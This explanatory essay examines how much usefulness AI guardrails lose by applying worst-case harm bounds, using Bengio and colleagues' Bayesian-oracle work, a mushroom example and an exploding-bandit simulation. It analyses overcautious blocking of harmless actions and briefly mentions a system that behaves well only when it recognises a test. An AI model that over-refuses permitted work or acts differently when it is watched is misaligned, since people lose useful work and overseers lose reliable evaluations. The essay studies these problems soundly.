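# The usefulness cost of pessimistic harm bounds for AI systems

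## What is a pessimistic harm bound, and what does it cost?

A pessimistic harm bound is an upper estimate of the probability that an AI system's action will cause harm. To compute it, the system considers every account of the world that the evidence has not yet made implausible and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives for the proposed action. If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, the system does not take the action. This method protects people even when nobody knows which account is correct, provided that the correct one is among those considered. It also blocks some helpful, harmless actions, because a single account that gives a high probability of harm is enough to block an action. The lost benefit is the method's usefulness cost.

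### An everyday case: wild mushrooms

In January 2026 California's health authorities urged residents not to pick or eat any wild mushrooms, because people easily confuse death caps, which can destroy the liver, with edible species (California Department of Public Health, *Death Cap Mushrooms Linked to Three Deaths*, 2026). By 22 May the department had counted 50 poisonings and four deaths since the previous November, against fewer than five cases in a typical year. Even experienced foragers may have difficulty telling the deadly species from safe ones, according to the department's *CDPH Warns of Rising Illnesses from Ongoing Unseasonal Bloom* (2026). But many Californians safely identify and eat wild mushrooms every day, as Healthy Central Sierra's *Fearless Foraging* points out, and a forager who follows the department's advice gives up those safe meals too.

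Nearly all the parts of the formal method appear in a forager's decision about whether to eat a mushroom. Suppose the mushroom is either an edible species or a death cap. Each possibility is a theory (also called a world model), a complete hypothesis about how the world works that gives a probability of harm for each action. Harm is a yes-or-no event that the safety specification forbids, in this case serious poisoning. Suppose the probability of harm from eating the mushroom is zero under the edible theory and 90 percent under the death-cap theory. The hypothesis space is the set of all theories under consideration, here just these two.

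The remaining numbers are also invented. Of 10,000 such mushrooms, 9,500 are edible and 500 are death caps, so the forager starts by giving the two theories prior weights of 95 and 5 percent. The forager then finds that the mushroom has a feature shared by 80 percent of the edible mushrooms and only 10 percent of the death caps. Among the 10,000, 7,600 edible mushrooms and 50 death caps have this feature, so the posterior weight of the death-cap theory is 50 in 7,650, or about 0.65 percent. In general, a theory's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data, rescaled so that the weights of all the theories add up to one.

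A guardrail is a check that permits or blocks each proposed action. Its harm threshold, C, is the highest estimated probability of harm that the guardrail permits. In this example C is 1 percent, which is much too high for a real meal but keeps the arithmetic simple. An average rule weights each theory's harm probability by that theory's posterior weight. This gives an estimate of about 0.6 percent, so the guardrail permits the meal. A worst-case rule uses the highest harm probability given by any theory in the retained set, meaning the theories still plausible enough to count. As long as the death-cap theory remains in that set, the estimate is 90 percent and the guardrail blocks the meal.

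The rule drops a theory when its relative posterior weight falls below the plausibility cutoff, α. With α at 0.1 percent, one feature is not enough evidence to drop the death-cap theory. If the forager finds a second, independent feature that is equally strong evidence, only 6,080 edible mushrooms and 5 death caps would match both, and the rule would drop the theory.

| | After one feature | After two features |
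|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight of the death-cap theory | 0.65% | 0.08% |
| Average rule (C = 1%) | estimate 0.6%, permits | estimate 0.07%, permits |
| Worst-case rule (C = 1%, α = 0.1%) | estimate 90%, blocks | estimate 0%, permits |

The bound can still fail. Five of the 500 death caps show both features, so a forager holding a death cap has a 1 percent chance of discarding the true theory and then eating the mushroom because the rule allows it. The failure probability, δ, is the chance of such a failure that the designer will accept. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set and makes such failures rarer, but blocks more dinners. The California advice is close to the extreme case, in which the death-cap theory stays in the set whatever features the forager reports.

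### The committee of wise humans

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, applied the idea to AI in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They ask the reader to imagine a committee of "wise" humans. Each member has a theory about the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. When someone proposes an action, each member states how likely it is to end in harm.

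The committee could vote, which amounts to averaging the members' probabilities. This works when the majority agrees with the member who is right, but it can fail badly when that member is in the minority. If nine of ten members put the risk at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 8 percent, the average is 0.89 percent. That is below the committee's 1 percent limit, so it approves the action. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the action is eight times as risky as the limit allows.

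The committee could instead follow its most worried member. Because one member is correct, the highest probability of harm that any member gives is a guaranteed upper bound on the true risk, and the committee can use it without finding out who is right. In the example, the committee would refuse to act. But since all ten members are equally likely to be right, nine out of ten refusals in situations like this one would be mistaken.

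Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues adjust the calculation by each theory's posterior weight, which makes a far-fetched theory count for less than a well-supported one. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio put the underlying rule more simply, saying that the AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm. He also observed that a system becomes too conservative if it wrongly counts an implausible hypothesis as plausible.

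The argument depends on the true theory having some prior weight. If it has none, the highest harm estimate among the remaining theories is not guaranteed to bound the actual harm. Designers therefore have a reason to make the hypothesis space very broad, but a broad space has more room for theories that predict harm where there is none.

### Why anyone wants such a rule

The usual way to check an AI system before release is to test it, often by having people try to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests find real faults, but a clean result proves little. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Conditions in use may also differ from those in the test. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*,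 calls such tests spot checks and worries that a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Nobody can try every possible query and answer in advance, but it may be feasible to assess each proposed action as it comes up.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet the kind of standard engineers apply to aircraft and nuclear power plants, where the developer must give positive, quantitative evidence that the system is safe. Their guaranteed-safe programme has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally this guarantee is a formal proof or, failing that, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

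A proof that a plan is safe "according to the world model" protects people only so far as the model is correct, and no one has a model of human beings or an economy that is certainly correct. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can take this uncertainty into account. In their example, the model may be wrong with some small probability at each step, so the guarantee weakens with every step. At 0.1 percent per step, a plan proved safe over 100 steps deserves about 90 percent confidence. With a pessimistic harm bound, the verifier checks the action against every model that remains plausible, rather than trusting one model and discounting the result. The limit it reports holds, up to the failure probability, whichever of those models is true.

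Dalrymple and colleagues also expect guaranteed-safe systems to remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees. Whether they can depends a good deal on how often the verifier refuses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, started a programme in 2024 partly to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". Its director now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, directs the programme's effort towards tools for formal verification and towards making society more resilient.

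### How to measure the usefulness cost

The usefulness cost of a cautious rule is the benefit lost by using it, compared with a stated reference. The most informative reference is a perfect-knowledge guardrail, which applies the same threshold C to the harm probability under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues included one, which they called the "cheating" guardrail, in a simulated test of their rules. Nobody can build one for the real world, but it is possible in a simulation because the experimenter sets the true theory.

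One measure is the share of false blocks, which are blocks of actions whose true harm probability is below the threshold. If the forager checks all 10,000 mushrooms for both features and applies the worst-case rule, it permits 6,080 edible mushrooms and 5 death caps, and blocks 3,420 edible mushrooms and 495 death caps. The rule has falsely blocked 36 percent of the edible mushrooms. It is also true that 87 percent of its blocks were false, which sounds far worse but describes the same result. A reported rate of false blocks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all actions below the threshold or a share of all blocks.

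Exaggerating a harm estimate reduces usefulness only when it pushes an acceptable action over the risk threshold. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, the bound is 0.9 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, the estimate is nine times too high, but the action still goes ahead.

A count of false blocks gives a truffle the same weight as a common field mushroom. Measuring the reward lost relative to the perfect-knowledge guardrail corrects for this by adding up the value of the blocked actions. When every mushroom is worth the same, the forager loses 3,420 meals out of 9,500, again 36 percent. If the rule blocks the rare and valuable finds, the loss is larger. Reward figures need harm figures beside them, because a lax guardrail can yield more reward than the perfect-knowledge one by allowing risky actions that the latter would block.

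Some of the lost usefulness appears only over whole tasks. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an episode ends when the guardrail rejects every available action. Robots can get stuck in a similar way. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that keeps planning but never moves. One cause is overly conservative collision margins, which rule out both of its possible first steps. Even a modest rate of false blocks can make most attempts at a task fail. If a guardrail falsely blocks one acceptable step in ten, independently each time, and a task requires ten particular steps with no alternatives, the system will finish the task about 35 percent of the time. If there are many equally good ways to proceed, the same guardrail might barely reduce usefulness.

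### The price of safety and the price of ignorance

A guardrail would forgo some benefit even if its harm estimates were exact rather than pessimistic. A third species of mushroom might be delicious but make one eater in fifty seriously ill. Its true harm probability is 2 percent, so a threshold of 1 percent rules it out even for a forager who can identify it perfectly. Bengio and colleagues built this kind of conflict into their simulation by making very high rewards the harmful event. They wanted to imitate situations in which what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

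The total loss therefore has to be split into two parts. Suppose a system gets 100 units of reward with no guardrail, 80 with the perfect-knowledge guardrail, and 30 with a worst-case rule that uses the same threshold. The first 20 units are lost to the safety standard. People may think the standard too strict, but better knowledge of the world would not recover those units. The other 50 are lost because of uncertainty about which theory is true, and more data, better inference or outside help could in principle recover them. Someone who compared the worst-case rule only with the unguarded system would attribute the whole loss of 70 units to pessimism.

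The standard also needs a baseline, because blocking an action is not always safe: if a guardrail blocks a patient's treatment, the patient is still ill. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes withholding an answer only when the predicted harm from giving it exceeds the predicted harm from withholding it by more than a threshold. The specifications in Ammann's programme can likewise limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A guardrail of this type does not count dangers that would exist anyway against an action, which by itself should keep some useful actions from being blocked.

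The maximum loss of usefulness from ignorance is not yet known. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems at the end of their paper, the first of which is "upper-bounding overcautiousness". They ask whether a rule can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and whether anyone can prove a limit on how much the rule hampers the agent. More data will not necessarily help because, as they point out, some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a forager who has never eaten anything from the north side of the hill has no evidence against the theory that everything growing there is poisonous, and a guardrail that gives the theory enough weight will block the meal that could refute it.

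## How does the worst-case rule work, and how often did it block actions when tested?

Bengio and colleagues presented the revised paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. They prove how small a designer can make the retained set without losing the guarantee, and they test the resulting guardrails in a simulated game. The proofs don't limit how overcautious the guardrails can be, so the game is the paper's only evidence of how much the rule reduces an AI system's usefulness.

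### A bound for independent observations

In the simplest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same source, as when a forager picks mushrooms at random from a hillside that never changes. If the true theory has a prior weight above zero and no two theories make identical predictions about the data, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 100 percent as observations accumulate, so from some point on it outweighs every rival.

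A guardrail for this case multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability that the theory gives for the proposed action. Its estimate is the harm probability from the theory with the largest product, so it needs no plausibility cutoff. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 60 percent and gives a harm probability of 2 percent, so its product is 0.012. A rival with a weight of 5 percent gives a harm probability of 50 percent, so its product is 0.025. The guardrail picks the rival and estimates the risk at 50 percent, which is 25 times too high.

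Once the true theory outweighs every other theory, this estimate cannot be too low. The theory the guardrail picks has at least as large a product of weight and harm probability as the true theory but no more weight, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

It is hard to know when that point has come. The timing depends on how much the rival theories' predictions differ. Suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory with the same prior weight as the true one gives heads a 90 percent chance. The true theory will typically outweigh the rival by 20 to 1 after about six tosses. If the rival gives heads a 51 percent chance, reaching the same lead takes about 15,000 tosses.

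If the true theory has no prior weight, the weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system with only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. Almost all the weight moves to one theory, then to the other, and keeps switching forever.

### When the system's actions shape the data

An AI system that acts in the world does not receive independent observations, because its choices affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never come to dominate. Suppose it has a prior weight of 1 percent and a single rival has the other 99 percent. The first observation is either a 0 or a 1. The true theory gives a 5 percent chance of a 1, while the rival predicts a 1 with certainty. One time in 20 the first observation is a 1, which cuts the true theory's weight to about 0.05 percent. Both theories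 treat every later observation as a fair coin toss, so no later observation can raise that weight.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If δ is 5 percent and the prior weight is 1 percent, the floor is 0.05 percent. In the example, the weight has a 5 percent chance of falling almost exactly to this floor, so a much higher floor could not hold in every case.

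The proof uses the value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. This value grows when the data are misleading, but if the true theory generates the data, it does not rise on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If nobody can expect to profit by holding a share, its price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times what the buyer paid. Otherwise, buying the share and selling it at that price would be profitable on average.

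In the forager example, two misleading features lowered the weight of the death-cap theory from 5 percent to 0.08 percent, about one sixty-first of its starting value. Under Ville's inequality, a fall that large can happen to at most 1.6 percent of death caps, and in the example it happened to 1 percent.

Multiplying each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts gives a product for that theory. The true probability of harm is the true theory's product divided by its weight. Both numbers are unknown, but the product cannot exceed the largest product among all the theories, and the weight is very unlikely to be below the floor. Dividing the largest product by the floor therefore gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

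This bound is often useless. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 percent and δ is 5 percent, the floor is 0.00005, and dividing by it multiplies the largest product by 20,000. A theory with a weight of 90 percent and a harm probability of 0.1 percent then produces a bound of 18. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound gives no information about the action's risk, but a guardrail that used it would still block the action.

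### Which theories the rule keeps

Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by discarding theories instead of dividing by a tiny number. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each theory whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The most plausible theory always stays. Once one theory fails the test, all those below it fail too, because their weights are no larger and the threshold is higher. The guardrail always keeps a finite number of theories, even if the hypothesis space is infinite.

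The main result requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the retained set at every step. As long as it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one for every action the system might consider. The true theory is likely to stay in the set because its weight is unlikely ever to fall as low as α, and any theory with a weight of at least α passes the test, since the combined weight it is compared with cannot exceed 1.

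The failure probability δ covers the whole run. A designer who sets δ at 5 percent accepts a 5 percent chance that the true theory will drop out at some point, even if the system takes a million actions. The harm threshold C, however, applies to each action separately, so a system whose bound holds can still cause harm by taking many actions that each carry a small permitted risk.

The condition also depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which the designer does not know because they do not know which theory is true. The designer has to assume a minimum for this weight, and a cautious assumption means a small α.

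Cohen and Hutter used an adjustable set of this kind earlier, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over a set of world models, and a single number controls the size of the set. The agent applies its pessimism to the choice of a whole policy, whereas the guardrail assesses one action at a time and can use a different theory to block each action.

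### An example with three theories

Suppose an AI system proposes to install an update on a hospital's records server, and the harm to avoid is losing patient records. The system considers three theories. Under the routine theory, the update is ordinary and the probability of harm is 0.1 percent. Under the conflict theory, the update may clash with another program, and the probability is 2 percent. Under the corruption theory, the server's disk is failing, and the probability is 60 percent. The theories' posterior weights are 90, 9 and 1 percent, respectively, and the harm threshold is 1 percent.

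The average rule adds up 0.90 × 0.001, 0.09 × 0.02 and 0.01 × 0.6 to get 0.0087, or 0.87 percent, so it permits the update. More than two thirds of that estimate comes from the corruption theory, despite its weight of only 1 percent.

The worst-case rule's decision depends on α, because the rule keeps a theory only if its share is at least α. The conflict theory has 9 percent of the weight, and it and the routine theory together have 99 percent, so its share is 9/99, or about 0.091. The rule keeps it if α is 0.05 and drops it if α is 0.1. The corruption theory's share is 0.01, so the rule keeps it only if α is 0.01 or less.

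| Rule | Theories that count | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | all three, by weight | 0.87% | permits |
| Worst-case rule, α = 0.1 | routine | 0.1% | permits |
| Worst-case rule, α = 0.05 | routine, conflict | 2% | blocks |
| Worst-case rule, α = 0.005 | all three | 60% | blocks |
| Largest product of weight and harm | corruption | 60% | blocks |

A small change in α reverses the decision for the same server and evidence. With α at 0.1, the worst-case rule is more permissive than the average rule because it excludes 10 percent of the posterior weight. The name "worst-case" is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a guardrail is.

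If the theories started with equal prior weights of one third and the designer wants δ to be 5 percent, α must be below about 0.017. Only one of the three α settings in the table meets this condition, and it produces an estimate of 60 percent. With α at 0.05, the designer could claim only that the true theory stays in the set with a probability of about 85 percent, and at 0.1 with about 70 percent.

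Whether blocking is right depends on how much one trusts the weights. If they are accurate, updates like this one will cause harm 0.87 percent of the time, which the threshold allows, and nine blocks out of ten will be false. But the posterior weights depend partly on the prior weights the designer chose. If the corruption theory really deserved 2 percent instead of 1, the average would rise to about 1.5 percent, and the average rule would block the update too. A worst-case rule that keeps all three theories blocks the update in both cases.

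### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

When the true theory is in the retained set, the highest harm probability is too high if any other theory in the set gives a higher figure than the true one, and correct otherwise. An average can err in either direction, but it lets low figures partly offset high ones, which a maximum does not.

The effect is stronger when the theories differ on which actions are dangerous. Suppose ten equally plausible theories remain, and there are ten possible actions. Under each theory, one action has a 5 percent probability of harm and the other nine are safe, but the dangerous action is different for each theory. With a threshold of 1 percent, the worst-case rule blocks all ten actions, even though nine of them are safe whichever theory is true. A guardrail can therefore be far more pessimistic than any theory it contains.

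The average rule estimates the risk of each action at 0.5 percent and permits all ten, including the dangerous one. Neither rule distinguishes the nine safe actions from the dangerous one. Doing so requires evidence about which theory is right, and a system that isn't allowed to act has to get that evidence some other way.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a "bandit", a standard machine learning problem modelled on a slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a reward. In this version, the bandit explodes if it pays out too much, ending the episode.

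Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, set at random at the start of an episode, and the agent can see them. A hidden list of ten ones and zeros determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on and have a one in the hidden list. For example, if five features are on and three of them count, the average reward is 3. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

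Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by giving them all equal weight and calculates the exact new weights after every reward. It prefers arms with a higher expected reward but does not always choose the best one. If one arm's expected reward is 2 higher than another's, the agent chooses it about 2.7 times as often.

The bandit explodes when a single reward exceeds a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues set this limit at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1 when averaged over random features and random hidden lists. Each time the agent uses an arm, the chance of an explosion is 1.7 percent if the arm's average reward is 2, 13 percent if it is 3, and 45 percent if it is 4.

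An episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated harm probability exceeds C, and the episode ends if no arms are left. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes. They compared the perfect-knowledge guardrail, the average rule, the worst-case rule at various values of α, and the rule that picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability.

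The paper makes modest claims for this test. A co-author who introduced Bengio and colleagues' work online described it as "basically maths plus some toy experiments", and agreed with likely critics that the hard part is building a system that can produce the weights and harm estimates. The game avoids that problem because a computer can update 1,024 weights exactly, so any loss of reward comes from the rules and not from faulty inference.

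### What happened in the game

At low values of α, the worst-case rule rejected almost every action. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little. The same happened when Bengio and colleagues raised the harm threshold, because the rule's estimates were so far above the true probabilities of harm that most actions still exceeded it.

When α was close to 1, the retained set shrank towards the single most plausible theory. The guardrail then rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but with C at 10 percent and a high α, its reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early.

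At middling values of α, the worst-case rule behaved much like the average rule. Sometimes it earned less and exploded more often, and sometimes the reverse. This weakens the case for the worst-case rule, since a designer who has to choose a middling α to keep the system useful might do as well with the average rule, which is simpler to compute.

Under the average rule, there were no explosions at small values of C, but at larger values explosions were frequent and the agent generally earned less than it did under the perfect-knowledge guardrail. The rule based on the largest product was about as conservative as the worst-case rule with a low α. The proof for that rule does not apply here, because the agent's observations are not independent and some of the hidden lists can make identical predictions.

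With C at 10 percent, the highest threshold, even the guardrail with perfect knowledge had a high rate of explosions. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action carried a 10 percent risk, an agent would have about a 93 percent chance of an explosion within 25 steps. This guardrail's harm estimates were exact, so the explosions happened because the threshold was too high for a task of that length.

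### Did the useful settings carry a guarantee?

With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the true one has a prior weight of about 0.1 percent. For a failure probability δ of 5 percent, α must be below 0.05 divided by 1,024, or about 0.00005. Once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the theorem offers no guarantee, because δ would have to be at least 100 percent.

At the first decision in an episode, all the theories still have equal weight, so the theory in tenth place has one tenth of the combined weight down to that point, and the theory in hundredth place has one hundredth. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore keeps ten theories, and which ten depends on an arbitrary ordering. A cutoff low enough for any guarantee keeps all 1,024.

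One of those 1,024 theories is that every feature counts. The guardrail must therefore treat an arm with three active features as if its average reward were 3, which means a 13 percent chance of an explosion. With C at 10 percent, it can permit only arms with two active features or fewer. The table compares the first decision under three of the guardrails. Its figures were calculated directly from the rules of the game with a limit of 4.1, not taken from the 10,000 simulated episodes.

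| First decision, C = 10% | Arms permitted | Permitted arms that are really too risky | Acceptable arms falsely blocked | Episodes that end before any action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-knowledge guardrail | 53% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Average rule | 38% | 21% | 43% | 1% |
| Worst-case rule with any guarantee | 5% | 0% | 90% | 57% |

The worst-case rule makes no dangerous mistakes here, but it blocks nine out of ten acceptable arms, and more than half of all episodes end before the agent acts. The average rule almost always lets the agent start, but about one in five of the arms it permits exceeds the risk threshold.

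The middling settings, which behaved like the average rule, therefore almost certainly carried no guarantee. Every value of α that satisfies the theorem's condition, for any δ below 100 percent, produces the results in the bottom row of the table. A guardrail that ends 57 percent of episodes at the first step behaves very differently from one that ends 1 percent of them. In this game, no setting gave a designer both the proof and a reasonable amount of reward.

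More data would do little to help the agents that do get started. Suppose an agent may use only an arm whose two active features are the third and the seventh. However often it uses that arm, it learns only about those two features, so the theories that differ about the other eight keep the same weight relative to one another. The rule blocks any arm with three or more of those other features for the whole episode, because the arm still has at least a 13 percent chance of exploding under one of the remaining theories. The agent earns an average of at most 2 per step, and usually 1 or less.

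Once the rule blocks an action, the agent cannot gather the evidence that would lift the block. The theorem guarantees only that the true theory stays in the set, so false theories may remain there indefinitely.

### How often the bound held

The theorem's condition may be much stricter than a particular problem requires, because it covers the worst possible luck in any hypothesis space. A designer could choose a larger α and check by simulation how often the bound holds.

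Bengio and colleagues tested how often the bound held by running another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. They compared the highest harm probability in the retained set with the true one. In this game, the theorem guarantees that the bound will hold at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. That is about 90 percent when α is 0.0001, but there is no guarantee when α is above 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees.

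The overall success rate obscures a serious problem. Bengio and colleagues looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent and found that the guardrail usually underestimated their danger when α was large. The overall rate was high because of less dangerous actions, for which even a fairly low estimate can exceed the true risk.

A bound that holds for 95 percent of all actions may therefore fail for most of the actions that matter. An underestimate is harmless if it is still above the threshold C. For example, if C is 10 percent, the guardrail still blocks an action with a true risk of 50 percent when it estimates the risk at 30 percent. But a designer who tunes α by simulation needs to know how often the guardrail permits actions whose true risk is above C, and the overall success rate does not measure that.

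The rate is also a poor measure of overcaution. An estimate satisfies the bound whether it equals the true harm probability or is 50 times too high, but only the overestimate can cause a false block.

### When the best rewards are the harmful ones

Caution sacrifices an unusually large amount of reward in this game because reward and safety conflict by design. If an arm has a higher expected reward under a theory, it also has a higher chance of exploding under that theory, so the worst-case rule tends to remove the most promising arms first.

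In many real tasks, harm and reward are less closely linked than in the game. A delivery robot gains nothing by hitting a pedestrian, and a guardrail that removes the routes with the highest collision risk may leave plenty of equally good ones. The same proportion of false blocks would probably reduce the robot's reward less than it reduces the game agent's.

Caution may also reduce usefulness more in other settings than in this game, because of other features of the game. The true theory is certain to be among the 1,024, which no designer can guarantee in the real world. Every reward also gives the agent direct evidence about the risk of an explosion, because the same hidden list determines both. A system that handles hospital records may make thousands of successful updates without learning much about the rare conditions in which an update destroys the data. Theories that predict harm would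 then take longer to lose their weight.

The results also changed when Bengio and colleagues changed the definition of harm. In their 2024 preprint, the limit was the true average reward of the best arm in that episode, so the best arm always had a 50 percent chance of exploding. Under that definition, the average rule had only slightly more explosions than the perfect-knowledge guardrail at larger values of C. In the revised version, where the limit does not depend on the hidden list, the average rule led to frequent explosions. The worst-case rule with a low α was extremely conservative in both versions. The evidence that strict pessimism reduces usefulness in this game is therefore stronger than the evidence about how dangerous it is to use an average instead.

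## How does the cost grow as the permitted harm shrinks?

Lowering the harm threshold C makes the AI system less useful in two ways. Fewer actions meet the threshold, and the guardrail needs more evidence before it can permit those that do. When the only evidence is a record of harmless trials, a threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials.

### How many harmless trials does it take?

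Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a routine software update destroys patient records less than 1 percent of the time. It installs the update on a series of test servers, treating each installation as an independent trial. If the true harm rate were 1 percent, the probability that n trials would all be harmless would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. After 299 harmless trials, either the harm rate is below 1 percent or the hospital has seen a result that had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

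Ruling out a harm rate of C or more with confidence 1 − δ requires enough trials, n, to bring (1 − C)ⁿ down to δ. For a small C, n is about ln(1/δ)/C. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the hospital needs about 300 trials for a threshold of 1 percent and about 3 million for a threshold of one in a million.

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering C. Cutting δ from 5 percent to 0.5 percent increases the number of trials by about 77 percent, whereas cutting C by a factor of ten multiplies the number of trials by ten.

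The formula assumes independent trials, and 300 installations on identical new servers reveal little about an old server with a failing disk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor suspects that test results are correlated, a growing run of successes can eventually lower the confidence that the assessor can justify. A very long run is also consistent with the tests all sharing one outcome, in which case they amount to little more than a single test. Confidence does not fall in this way if the system is simple enough that it might have no faults at all.

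### The same count in posterior weights

The arithmetic is nearly the same for a guardrail that weighs theories. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to two theories, one that the update is harmless and one that its harm rate is just above C. Each harmless trial multiplies the second theory's weight, relative to the first's, by about 1 − C. If C is 1 percent, the first harmless trial lowers the second theory's weight from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

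For a failure probability δ of 5 percent, the plausibility cutoff α must be below 0.025 in this example. The worst-case rule then blocks the update until it drops the rival theory, which takes about 365 harmless trials if the threshold C is 1 percent and about 3.7 million if C is one in a million. The rule would need only six harmless trials to drop a theory that gave the update a 50 percent chance of harm, so the theories that block an action longest are those that put its risk only slightly above C.

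If the update carries some real risk, the wait is longer. Bengio and colleagues point out that, when observations are independent, the logarithm of the true theory's lead over a rival grows on average at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two theories' predictions differ. This divergence shrinks towards zero as the true risk approaches C. The table applies the formula to a small C and a rival that predicts a harm rate just above C.

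| True harm rate of the action | Average number of trials needed, relative to a harmless action |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 |
| One tenth of C | 1.5 |
| Half of C | 6.5 |
| Nine tenths of C | about 190 |

If C is one in a million, an action with half the permitted risk would therefore need about 24 million trials before it is allowed. Actions with risk far below the limit are allowed much sooner than borderline ones, which may stay blocked in practice however valuable they are.

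These counts apply when the only evidence about an action is its own record. Theories can also make other predictions that are quicker to test. For example, a disk check that takes a few seconds might refute the theory that the hospital's disk is failing, which would otherwise take thousands of installations to refute. When no such test exists, the trials have to come from test servers, simulations or human practice, because blocked actions produce no data.

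### Dividing a lifetime's risk

C applies to each action separately, but people care about the total risk. With C at 10 percent, the risk of an explosion over a 25-step episode of the bandit game could reach 93 percent. To keep that risk to 10 percent, a designer would need a C of about 0.4 percent.

If a system takes T actions and each has a harm probability of at most C, the chance of any harm is at most T × C, whether or not the harms are independent. To keep the lifetime risk at or below R, a designer therefore has to set C at about R/T. For a lifetime risk of 1 percent over a million actions, C is one in 100 million.

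Suppose a system will take T = 1 million actions, and the permitted probability of harm over its working life is R = 1 percent. Dividing that risk equally among the actions allows each one a probability of harm of C = R/T, or 1 in 100 million. Certifying an action at that level with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/C harmless trials. That is 300 million trials, or 300 times as many actions as the system will ever take. A shorter working life doesn't improve this ratio, because the number of trials is about 3T/R, which is always 3/R times the number of actions.

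Harm can also happen when the bound fails, so the designer must add the failure probability δ to R when bounding the total chance of harm. With R at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the designer can promise only that this total is at most 6 percent. To promise 1 percent, the designer could set R and δ to half a percent each, but C would then be one in 200 million and each action would need more than a billion harmless trials.

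### When useful actions are really too risky

More evidence helps only if the action's true risk is below the threshold C. The table extends the earlier bandit-game calculation for the first decision of an episode to lower values of C, again using a worst-case rule with a guarantee.

| Harm threshold C | Highest average reward permitted with perfect knowledge | Episodes that end before any action: perfect-knowledge guardrail | Episodes that end before any action: worst-case rule |
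|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3% | 57% |
| 1% | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.001% | none permitted | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.01 percent, even a guardrail given the true theory permits only arms that earn nothing on average. At 0.001 percent it permits no arms, because random noise gives even the worst arm about a 2 in 100,000 chance of exploding. The gap between the two guardrails, which is the loss from not having the true theory, widens at first and then closes, so by the last row the whole loss comes from the safety standard.

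Everyday activities can fail a strict threshold too. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American road death rate in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a ten-mile drive has about a one in 9 million chance of involving a death. A perfect-knowledge guardrail with the threshold C set at one in 100 million would forbid the trip, unless it measured the risk relative to the alternative.

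### The miles needed to certify a self-driving car

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the same formula as the hospital, counting each mile as a trial and each death as a harm. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

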